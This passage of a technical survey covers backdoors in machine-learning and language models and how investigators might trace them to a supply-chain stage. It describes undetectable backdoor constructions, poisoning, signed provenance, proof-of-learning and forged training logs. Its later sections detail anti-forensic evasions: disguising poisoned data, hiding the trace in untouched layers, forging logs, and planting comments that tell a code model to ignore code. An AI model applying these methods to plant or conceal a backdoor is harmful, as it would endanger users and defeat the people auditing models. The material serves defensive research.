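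Non-replicability would make it hard for D to show that its one bad output came from a backdoor. D could replay the logged input exactly and get the same insecure code, but any change to the request would invalidate the signature, and the model would behave normally. D could not measure an attack success rate on new requests, so the bad output might look like an oddity of one prompt. If investigators later found the matching private key on someone's computer, they would know that this person could use the backdoor. That would not prove the person had inserted it, because attackers can share or sell keys.

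### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

The stronger result applies to a much narrower class of models. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of cosine units:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

An honest developer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution, draws each *b*ᵢ at random too, and trains only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker picks a secret *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *s*⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

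$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, and so does the model's answer. To anyone without *s*, the altered numbers look like ordinary random ones. Anyone who could tell them apart could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Giving the examiner the training data does not help, because the attacker trains on the right data with the right algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers.

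Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random points are spread slightly more widely along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

The cosine backdoor is easy to copy because its trigger is always the same change. Anyone with a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get *s*. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and undetectable from the weights.

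### Larger networks and unlimited computing power

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. For each column of weights *w*ⱼ that it alters, the new column is

$$\tilde w_j = w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s$$

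where η*ⱼ* is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ*ⱼ* is a random number that sets how much of *s* to add. The proof compares this model with a clean copy that has only the noise, *w*ⱼ + η*ⱼ*. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Having the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting them leaves exactly that problem. The result therefore covers an investigator who compares successive versions.

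But that investigator would still see the noise. Choudhary and colleagues reason that the noisy copy is harmless, so any sound detector must pass it and therefore the backdoored model too. An investigator trying to identify a stage has a different aim, and if B's release differed from A's model by random noise in a few layers, D would have good reason to ask B why.

The experiments also show a gap between the theorem and real networks. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, from 86.8% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore distinguish many of the backdoored models from their noisy copies. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become ever wider, so this result doesn't contradict it. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same images, with an attack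 success rate of 99.6%.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers an examiner with unlimited computing power. The networks it studies can be deep, but the first layer must be a grid of random numbers, *A*, that stays fixed during training and compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

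The attacker picks a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws *A* so that *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the model gives nearly the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, although the two inputs differ in every position. This is a different kind of backdoor from the others. It makes distant inputs look alike to the model, whereas the loan backdoor makes similar inputs get opposite answers.

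No test of the weights can have an advantage greater than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is roughly 1% when there are 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find a suitable *z* by trying every possibility, but that would not show tampering, because honestly drawn grids also have such lists. The attacker has *z* without searching for it, and the search is infeasible for anyone else if lattice problems are hard.

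Bogdanov and colleagues point out that developers could use the same technique to prove that they trained a model. A developer would reveal *z*, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs. But an attacker has no reason to reveal *z*.

| Result | Networks | Examiner who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, can only query the model | One-way functions exist |
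| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | One hidden layer | Efficient, reads the weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | One hidden layer | Efficient, reads the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Efficient, reads the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Any, reads the weights | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep others from using the backdoor |

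Nobody has proved the assumptions in the table, and a proof of any of them would also show that P does not equal NP. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would make the cosine backdoor detectable. It would also let outsiders exploit the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues, but would not make it detectable. A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would undo the ReLU result and the extension to image classifiers. That extension already has a weaker guarantee than cryptographers usually want, because it shows only that the examiner's advantage tends to zero, not how quickly.

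None of the weight-reading results in the table covers a language model like D's. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work by Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) that extends to language models. It uses a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation to scramble a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. This approach is far from practical, and even the honest models have to contain scrambled circuits.

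### Attackers who can only supply data

All the attackers described so far choose weights or random numbers directly. A contractor who supplies B with training examples cannot, and has to rely on training to teach the model the backdoor. Kaneko argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that such an attacker cannot have the secrecy that cryptography offers.

Every backdoor needs a rule for deciding whether an input contains the trigger. Suppose the attacker labels a set of examples *S* according to a secret rule, and training on them produces a working backdoor. Then anyone can predict whether a new input *x* is a trigger by training a model on *S* and checking whether the backdoor activates:

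$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

Here *B* is 1 if the model shows the payload and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a method for learning the rule, and an investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training cannot install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. One key was a single position in the input. As the number of examples grew, the attacker's success and the investigator's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. The other key made recovering the rule as hard as solving a known cryptographic problem, and neither the attacker nor the investigator did better than chance.

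D would struggle to use this result because it requires many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs, and D has one bad output. The theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting the backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. It also applies only when the attacker's secret reaches the model through the labels, which excludes poisoned inputs optimised around the secret. Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weight differences as a practical example of Kaneko's argument, since those backdoors all came from fine-tuning on poisoned data.

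The distinction could help D narrow the list of suspects. If D found a signature checker in the weights, a contractor who had supplied only ordinary labelled examples would be an unlikely culprit. The more likely suspects would be people who could alter the weights or the training program, such as staff at A, B or C, or whoever made the adapter.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who has a particular suspicious input, as D does. They describe the problem as a game:

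1. The attacker chooses a function *f* that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

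The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The two functions would differ on the same input, and nothing would show which one had been altered. Investigators comparing two versions of a model have a similar problem if they can't be sure which came first.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

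$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(𝓕), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions 𝓕 is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a fresh function from a small sample of the suspect's own answers and check whether it agrees with the suspect on the given input. If the trigger is rare, the sample will probably miss the inputs that the attacker changed, so the fresh function will tend to give the original answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. The constants in the proof sketch give the defender at least about a 98.5% chance of winning when the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. If ε is one in 1,000 instead, the guarantee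 is no better than chance. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the attacker's changes would have to be extremely rare for this strategy to work.

This defence also takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Decision trees have an even quicker defence, which checks whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for general circuits of reasonable size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can scramble *f*\* so that even an examiner who has both the function and the trigger can't recognise the trigger as one. They add that a defender who knew how the function was made might still succeed. In their construction, anyone with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

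### Removing a backdoor without finding it

D may be able to protect its customers even if nobody can detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose making several copies of each input, adding different random noise to each copy, and averaging the model's outputs. Inputs that differ only slightly then get similar answers, so a small trigger has little effect. The noise must be larger than the trigger, and an attacker who knows how much noise D adds can design a larger trigger. More noise also makes the model less accurate. The method suits numerical inputs such as images, but it is less clear how D would add a little noise to a request for code.

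Christiano and colleagues also describe later work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in which a defender corrects the answers of a possibly backdoored model using only queries to it. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed efficient methods for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial. For another restricted class of functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model.

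Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make a network immune to gradient descent, the standard training method, by running three copies of it side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any one weight affects only one copy, so the output stays the same and gradient descent changes nothing. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, fine-tuning on about 500 clean images left the attack success rate above 99% for two of three networks on CIFAR-10. On photographs of house numbers, a similar treatment reduced the rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18.

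None of these methods identifies who planted the backdoor. If D repairs its model, it should keep an untouched copy, since the repaired one may no longer respond to the trigger.

### What this means for naming a stage

Suppose D knows that either B or C planted an undetectable backdoor and thinks the two equally likely. Let δ be the greatest advantage that any efficient test has in distinguishing a backdoored stage from a clean one. A test's chance of raising an alarm can differ by at most δ between a chain in which B is guilty and an entirely clean chain. The same is true if C is guilty, so between the two guilty chains it can differ by at most 2δ. D's chance of naming the right company from the weights is therefore at most

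$$\frac12+\frac{2\delta}{2}=\frac12+\delta$$

If δ is 1%, D can do no better than 51%, however many versions it has.

This limit applies only if D has no triggered input. If D's logs contain one, D can run it through each version of the model and see which version first gives the bad answer, even if the trigger is a signature that nobody can copy. In the other constructions the trigger is the same change every time, so D could work it out by comparing one triggered input with the same input without the trigger, then test it as often as necessary.

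The proofs also leave out evidence from outside the model, such as B's server logs, messages between employees or a witness who saw the key. Even in the cosine attack, where the training data is clean and the weights look normal, the attacker has to control the random numbers. If B could show that someone else had chosen them, D could rule out that attack at B's stage.

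## The view that only records made during development can name a contributor

It may be impossible to identify who inserted a backdoor without evidence from outside the model. Shan and colleagues, who invented traceback from training data, partly accept this. They write that assigning blame will "only be possible with the availability of an effective data provenance tool", and that a person should confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Their method only identifies training examples, so company B also needs a trustworthy record of who delivered each one.

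Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins follow logs from one event back to the one that caused it. Shan and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for training, where any example may have contributed. Developers therefore have to write down in advance who supplied or changed what. The provenance records that take the least work to produce only identify files. Records that take more work let an outsider check how a developer turned one file into the next.

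### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If laboratory A publishes the hash of its model, D can check that a copy from another website is identical. But someone who can replace the model on a website can often also replace the hash posted there, so A also signs the hash with its private key.

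A model usually comes as a folder of files. Under OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, the signer hashes every file in the folder and signs a list of the hashes. The signature covers the chat template as well as the weights, so an outsider who later edits the template will invalidate the signature.

Developers can lose long-lived private keys, and thieves can copy them. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses temporary keys instead. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email address, and receives a certificate that ties the account to a key for about ten minutes. Sigstore records each signature in a public log designed to let outsiders notice if anyone deletes or alters an entry. The log shows when A signed its release. If A later removed a backdoor and gave investigators the cleaned model as the original,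 the cleaned model's hash would not match the log entry.

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If B's fine-tuning taught its model a backdoor, B's signature covers the backdoor too, and D's check still succeeds. The signature also identifies the publisher only as whoever controlled the account or key, and an attacker can steal either.

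### Linking one stage to the next

To show that it built on B's model, C has to sign a statement about its own work, because signing each release separately doesn't show this. In-toto, a framework for software supply chains, provides a format in which each party lists the hashes of the files it started from and those it produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a software build should contain and grades how far others can trust it. The lowest grade only requires that the statement exist, while at higher grades the service that ran the build signs it, which makes it harder for the developer to falsify.

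Software engineers designed both systems for ordinary programs, but fine-tuning fits the same pattern. Writing *h* for a hash, a complete chain for D's coding assistant would look like this:

| Signer | Started from | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| A | *h*(text collection) | *h*(base model) |
| B | *h*(base model), *h*(B's examples) | *h*(B's release) |
| Adapter's maker | *h*(starting model), *h*(maker's examples) | *h*(adapter) |
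| C | *h*(B's release), *h*(adapter), merge and compression settings | *h*(D's file) |

D hashes the file on its disk and finds the same hash in C's statement. C's statement also contains the hash of B's release, which leads D to B's statement, and so on back to A. D now knows whom to ask and which exact versions to test for the trigger.

B could extend the chain to its contractors by having each one sign what it delivers. B would build a Merkle tree by hashing every example, then hashing those hashes in pairs until one was left, and would only have to publish that final hash. To prove that a particular example was in a set of 80,000, B would reveal the example and 17 other hashes, keeping the rest of the data private. If CodeTracer then identified 20 poisoned files, the contractor who had signed them would find it hard to deny delivering them. B also couldn't frame the contractor by adding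 files to the delivery afterwards.

An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, data sets and licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing the parts of a program, now have fields for models and data. D can use such a list to decide where to look, but it contains only what its author declared. If C falsely names A's model as the parent instead of B's, a signature on the list proves only that C made the declaration.

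Now suppose C signs nothing. The hash of D's file then matches no signed statement. The signatures from A and B are still valid, but they cover files that D doesn't have. An ancestry test might show that D's file is related to B's release, but not whether C merged an adapter, trained the model further or edited the template. D can still run B's signed release with the trigger, which may clear or implicate B. But if that release behaves normally, D can't tell whether C or the adapter's maker was responsible, or even which adapter C used.

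D might be able to fill this gap without C's help. Merging and compression usually involve no randomness, so D could take B's signed release, guess the adapter and settings, and repeat C's work. If the result has the same hash as D's file, C added nothing else. A mismatch wouldn't show that C had added something, since a different version of the compression software could also cause one.

The same check works when C signs a statement but lies in it. It fails for fine-tuning, because training almost never gives exactly the same weights twice. If B leaves a poisoned data set out of its statement, D can't expose the omission by retraining the model and comparing hashes.

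### How a verifier checks a training run

The fullest record of a training run is a training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the settings, the data and the weights saved during training. Repeating an entire run from its transcript would take as much computation as the original, so verifiers repeat selected parts.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version. It was meant for ownership disputes, since someone who stole a model can't produce a log of its training. The developer logs the weights every *k* steps and, for every step, the settings, the list of examples used and a hash of those examples. The developer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. The examples can stay private until there is a dispute, because their hashes already commit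 the developer to them.

The verifier then works through the log:

1. Check the starting weights. If the developer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test compares the weights with the claimed distribution. The test is sensitive: for one image network, a single training step was enough to make it fail.
2. For each pass through the data, find the largest changes between one set of saved weights and the next. Honest training tends to move in small steps, so a false log is more likely to contain a jump.
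3. Obtain the examples for those intervals, check their hashes and repeat the *k* steps.
4. Accept the interval if the repeated weights *W*′ are close enough to the logged ones:

$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

The tolerance δ is necessary because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on an image network trained on CIFAR-10, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two independently trained networks. Repeating one training step gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave about 0.96. Software settings that reduce this randomness cut the whole-run error to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help on a larger network. Verifiers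 therefore have to check short intervals of training one at a time.

Saving the weights once per pass through the data was frequent enough in these experiments, and many developers already do this. For a model with 7 billion weights, 100 copies would need about 1.5 terabytes of storage.

When B fine-tunes A's model, B starts from A's weights, so Jia and colleagues propose a "chain of trust" in which B's log is valid only if A's is. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for its logs, so three honest logs that each had a 95% chance of passing would all pass about 86% of the time. If A kept no log, B can still document its own fine-tuning, but nobody can check A's pretraining in this way.

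### Which lies about training data can a transcript expose?

A thief is a weaker opponent than a developer who trained the model and wants to hide what went into it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) consider such a developer in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They assume that the developer hands over a transcript, possibly with a false data set, and they combine the earlier checks with two new ones.

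The first relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just read. For an example *d* and saved weights *W*, they measure

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d',W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d,W)$$

where 𝓛 is the loss and *D*ᵥ is a set of examples that the developer held back from training. The difference is large when the model predicts *d* much better than text it has never seen. On average it peaks in the first weights saved after the model trained on *d*, then fades. If the peak is missing, the developer probably did not train on that data at that point.

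The second check ties the order of the examples to their content. The developer must derive the random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, from the data set itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here *H* is a hash function, ∘ joins its outputs end to end, and *s*_rand is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs. Changing one character of one example gives a different seed and an unrelated order. B therefore can't train on one data set and later find another that would explain the same weights, because the new data set would give an order inconsistent with the saved weights.

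Choi and colleagues tested several kinds of cheating on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens.

| Cheat | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights; no memory of the data before the join |
| Hiding the jump by inventing weights in between | No memory of the data supposedly used there |
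| Claiming data that the model never saw | Too few examples with the expected rise in memory |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, then a failed repeat of that interval |

With a sample of 1% of the data, the new checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the training run, not counting any intervals that the verifier repeats.

Undeclared data is the form of cheating that matters most for backdoors and the hardest to catch. The memory check can't catch it because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples. In the tests, one interval looked suspicious after the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more text from GitHub. A backdoor can need far less. The 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues contained less text than the model in these tests read in a single training step. Choi and colleagues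 say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

This weakness matters if B is hiding something. But if a contractor secretly poisoned B's data and B logged everything honestly, the transcript contains the poisoned examples, their hashes and the steps that used them. B can search the logged examples with the traceback methods and use the result in its defence.

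### False logs and forged data

The original checks for proof-of-learning were easy to fool. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) made false logs that passed verification, using a small fraction of the computation that training requires. The logs exploited the tolerance for noise and the rule for choosing which intervals to repeat. Lowering a fixed tolerance doesn't fix this, because a forger can log even smaller changes in the weights and honest logs may start to fail. Setting the tolerance in proportion to the size of each change stopped every attack known at the time, but the team concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

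A different objection would apply even to a log whose saved weights are all real. At each step, training uses only the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, called this forgeability. A developer can forge a batch *B* by finding other examples *B̃* such that

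$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla \ell(x) - \frac{1}{|\tilde B|}\sum_{x \in \tilde B} \nabla \ell(x) \right\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

B could replace each poisoned batch in its log with a harmless one and leave the saved weights unchanged. A verifier who repeated the training step would get almost the same weights and accept the false data. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a log cannot formally prove that a developer did not use a particular example. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies this kind of forgery to a developer who is accused of using certain data and produces a log without it.

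Whether this works in practice depends on how small ε can be. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors left by existing forging methods with the ordinary noise of repeating a training step. When they replaced an entire batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise in two common number formats and about 100 times the noise in bfloat16, a coarser format. A verifier who had measured the noise would reject the forged logs.

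Replacing one example in a large batch was much easier, and the error sometimes came close to the noise. This case should worry D most, since B would only have to hide a few poisoned examples among many clean ones. Forging was still unreliable, working best on examples the model had already learned well and worst early in training. A forger also has to replace an example every time the training run used it. The largest model in these tests had under 6 million weights, so the results may not apply to a model like D's.

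Verifiers also have trouble deciding how much error to allow. For a small image network, Suliman and colleagues found errors of around 10⁻⁸ when they repeated steps on the same type of graphics processor and up to 10⁻⁶ on a different one. A verifier who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would reject honest logs from the other processor. Baluta and colleagues would require the original hardware and software and allow no error. Existing forging methods fail that test, but the original hardware may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

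Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable replacements are. They proved that, under certain conditions on the model, the volume of data points whose gradient comes within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If ε is 0.01 and *d* − *r* is 20, this is 10⁻²⁰. A forger is therefore very unlikely to find a replacement by sampling ordinary data and would have to construct a strange one, which a statistical test might pick out. The theorem treats data as points in a continuous space, though, whereas text consists of separate tokens.

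Thudi and colleagues prove that as batches grow, the chance of forging one with ordinary data from the same source approaches certainty. This is compatible with the previous result, despite seeming to contradict it, because averages over large batches tend to resemble one another. Larger batches make forging easier at a fixed tolerance, but a stricter tolerance quickly makes it harder at a fixed batch size.

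These forgeries all start from a finished training run. If B had published the hashes of its examples as it trained, any replacement would have the wrong hash, so B would have had to plan the deception from the start. Choi and colleagues argue that deriving the data order from the data set also rules out this kind of forgery.

### Recording or proving every step

Recent systems try to check training while it happens. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a small program runs beside the training software and writes a signed entry for each step. The entry contains a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can remove one unnoticed. The program commits to the data for a step before choosing at random whether to repeat the step, and by default it repeats 1% of steps. Because the steps are repeated during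 training, the developer doesn't need to store thousands of copies of the model or find the same hardware years later.

If repeating steps were the only safeguard, a developer who secretly changed the data in *m* steps would escape detection with probability 0.99ᵐ, which is about 8% for 250 steps but 99% for a single step. Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly through training and caught nearly all of them at the amounts that earlier work had found sufficient for poisoning. They ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and on several processors it increased training time by at most 19%. The system also lets outsiders check whether a model was trained on a particular piece of text, so if D had found a suspicious example in a public data set, it could check whether B's training run had included it.

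However, the program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's output, copy its code or modify it undetected, but someone planting a backdoor at B would have good reason to try.

Hardware attestation moves that trust to the chip's manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a hash of the program with a key that the manufacturer built in. If B fine-tuned its model there, the signed statement could include hashes of the data and the resulting weights. The method is fast, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, but it also requires trust in the software that isolates the program.

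Zero-knowledge proofs avoid relying on a chip maker. They let B prove to anyone that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. B first publishes commitments to its weights and examples. Like hashes, these prevent B from changing the contents later. B then proves that each training step followed from them. Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for adapters on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 1.4 to 2.9 days. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors and can combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. Both systems benefit because an adapter leaves the base model's weights fixed.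 Proving all of A's pretraining would be a far larger job.

Some proofs of training cannot connect a backdoor with a supplier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, proves that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on chosen text, but the proof does not cover the training data.

VeriLoRA and VFT do tie the weights to particular examples, but the proof is still valid if some of those examples are poisoned. D would still need B to reveal the examples behind the commitment. B could refuse, but it could not substitute a cleaner set. If B revealed them, investigators could search the examples the model was actually trained on and use any contractor's signature on the poisoned ones to identify whose account had supplied them.

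## Does the evidence survive attackers who expect an investigation?

A contractor who knows that B signs and logs every delivery has good reason to make the poisoned examples hard to find. Someone at B or C who expects investigators to compare versions of the model has a similar motive. Security researchers call such precautions anti-forensics, and several teams have tested them by using them against their own methods. Each test has to measure whether the backdoor still works as well as whether the method does, because an evasion that ruins the backdoor is of no use to the attacker.

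### Disguising poisoned data

Shan and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who could not control training but could read all the training data, knew the model's design and the traceback method, and could change each input value by up to 10%. They ran their main tests on seven of their nine combinations of attack and dataset.

Their method groups training examples by their effect on the model, so an attacker might try to make poisoned examples affect it much as clean ones do. The table shows the results for a face recognition model as this disguise became stronger. The first column gives the distance between the effects of poisoned and clean examples.

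| Distance from clean data | Attack success rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 434.5 (no disguise) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 290.4 | 89.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 184.8 | 64.3% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| 110.3 | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| 59.0 | 0% | nothing to trace | nothing to trace |

The disguise weakened the backdoor far more than it weakened the traceback. Poisoned examples teach a backdoor by pushing the model's weights in a direction that clean examples do not, and the traceback method measures that push. A weaker push makes the examples harder to recognise, but it also makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn. An attacker may still want a backdoor that works 28% of the time, but the investigator could trace that one too.

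Another evasion adds harmless "helper" examples to fill the gap between the poisoned and clean groups. In the face recognition model, 10,000 of them cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 21.0%, and precision was still 94.1%. A CIFAR-10 attack that used far fewer poisoned images was more fragile, with ten helper images lowering its success rate from 86.1% to 13.1%.

Some evasions barely weakened the attack but did little to hide the poisoned examples. Shan and colleagues tried to split these examples into two distant groups, so that the investigator might find only one. The attack still succeeded 97–98% of the time, but the investigator's precision and recall also stayed at about 97%. Examples with the same trigger and purpose affected the model in similar ways, and the researchers could not move the two groups far apart. When they put two different triggers into one input, precision and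 recall stayed above 98.4%. Even when the attacker poisoned half of the training data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

These results come from classifiers and may not carry over to a coding assistant, since the same method missed many of the poisoned files behind backdoored code completions. Gao and colleagues attribute those misses to disguised code, but this does not seem to fully explain their own figures. For the payload that fills in web-page templates unsafely, the method missed 63% of the files from the simplest attack, which leaves the unsafe call in plain view, but only 17% to 42% of the files from three attacks that hide the call. The attacks that hide the call also had higher success rates, at 57% to 72% compared with 52%, so disguising the code need not make an attack less effective.

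CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues designed for code, did much better. They tested it on the template payload against two attackers who knew how it worked. One padded the malicious function with unrelated code so that the search for similar code would overlook it, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files. The other added comments telling the language model to ignore the code around them, and CodeTracer missed 2%. It missed at most 3% when nobody tried to evade it. It also missed only 2% when the unsafe behaviour was spread over several functions that were harmless on their own.

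Padding may fail because the shortlist has 500 places, so a poisoned file can drop a long way in the ranking and still be on it. This seems likelier than Gao and colleagues' explanation, which is that CodeTracer scores each function separately. This attacker put the padding inside the malicious function, where separate scoring offers no protection. With a shortlist of 250, CodeTracer missed 5% to 9% of the poisoned files even without evasion, so an attacker might do better against a shorter list.

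They did not report how well the backdoors worked after either evasion, so any loss of effectiveness is unknown. One of their eight standard attacks suggests that hiding the payload may make a backdoor less effective. It replaces part of the payload, such as the word "render", with random text, so a poisoned file need not contain the complete unsafe call. This attack had the lowest success rate of the eight, at 17% to 23%, and CodeTracer still missed only 2% to 3% of its poisoned files.

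### Moving the backdoor to other layers

Unlike a contractor, someone who controls training can choose which weights change. Khilar tested how this choice affects the method that recovers trigger words from weight differences. The method scans a model's first nine layers and had found the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then took the role of increasingly well-informed attackers.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered | Attack success rate |
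|---|---|---|
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | About 1.00 |
| Then retrained those six layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | 0.98 to 1.00 on GPT-2-medium |
| Or filled those six layers with harmless changes | 6 of 8 with each of two fillers | Unaffected |
| Left the first thirteen layers unchanged and filled them with noise | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Did the same with changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | 0.77 on average |
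| Trained the model against the method's own measure | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | 1.00 |

The method worked against the attackers who left only six layers unchanged because the trace of the trigger moved to the next layers up. In one such model, the trigger ranked in the thousands in the unchanged layers but first in the seventh and ninth layers, which the method also scans. Khilar chose how far to scan after seeing where this attacker's trace went, so the result partly reflects fitting the method to the attack. The misses all came from one trigger, "Pelican dossier", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder", so the three rows are closer to one result than to three independent ones.

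An attacker can move the trace beyond the scanned range by leaving thirteen layers unchanged. If the attacker does only that, the method detects that those layers are unchanged and scans the first changed layers instead. It then found the trigger in 4 of 8 models. If the attacker makes changes in those thirteen layers too, nothing prompts the method to scan further, and it failed on all 16 models.

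Khilar counts four of the eight backdoors as lost when the attacker used filler from a real clean model, but random noise of the same size did no damage. Changes from real fine-tuning have a structure that disturbs what the later layers receive, whereas random noise mostly does not. The filler that best preserves the backdoor is therefore the one that looks least like ordinary training. Fine-tuning usually concentrates its effect in a few strong directions and random noise has none, so an investigator might recognise the noise without finding the trigger, though Khilar did not test this. Recognising the noise would not prove that there was a backdoor, but D could reasonably ask B why thirteen layers of its release contained it.

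### Why the suspect's weights are a poor guide to where to look

Khilar tried three rules that use the suspect model to infer which layers were trained, then scan only those layers. Each rule gave the attacker a way to steer the search.

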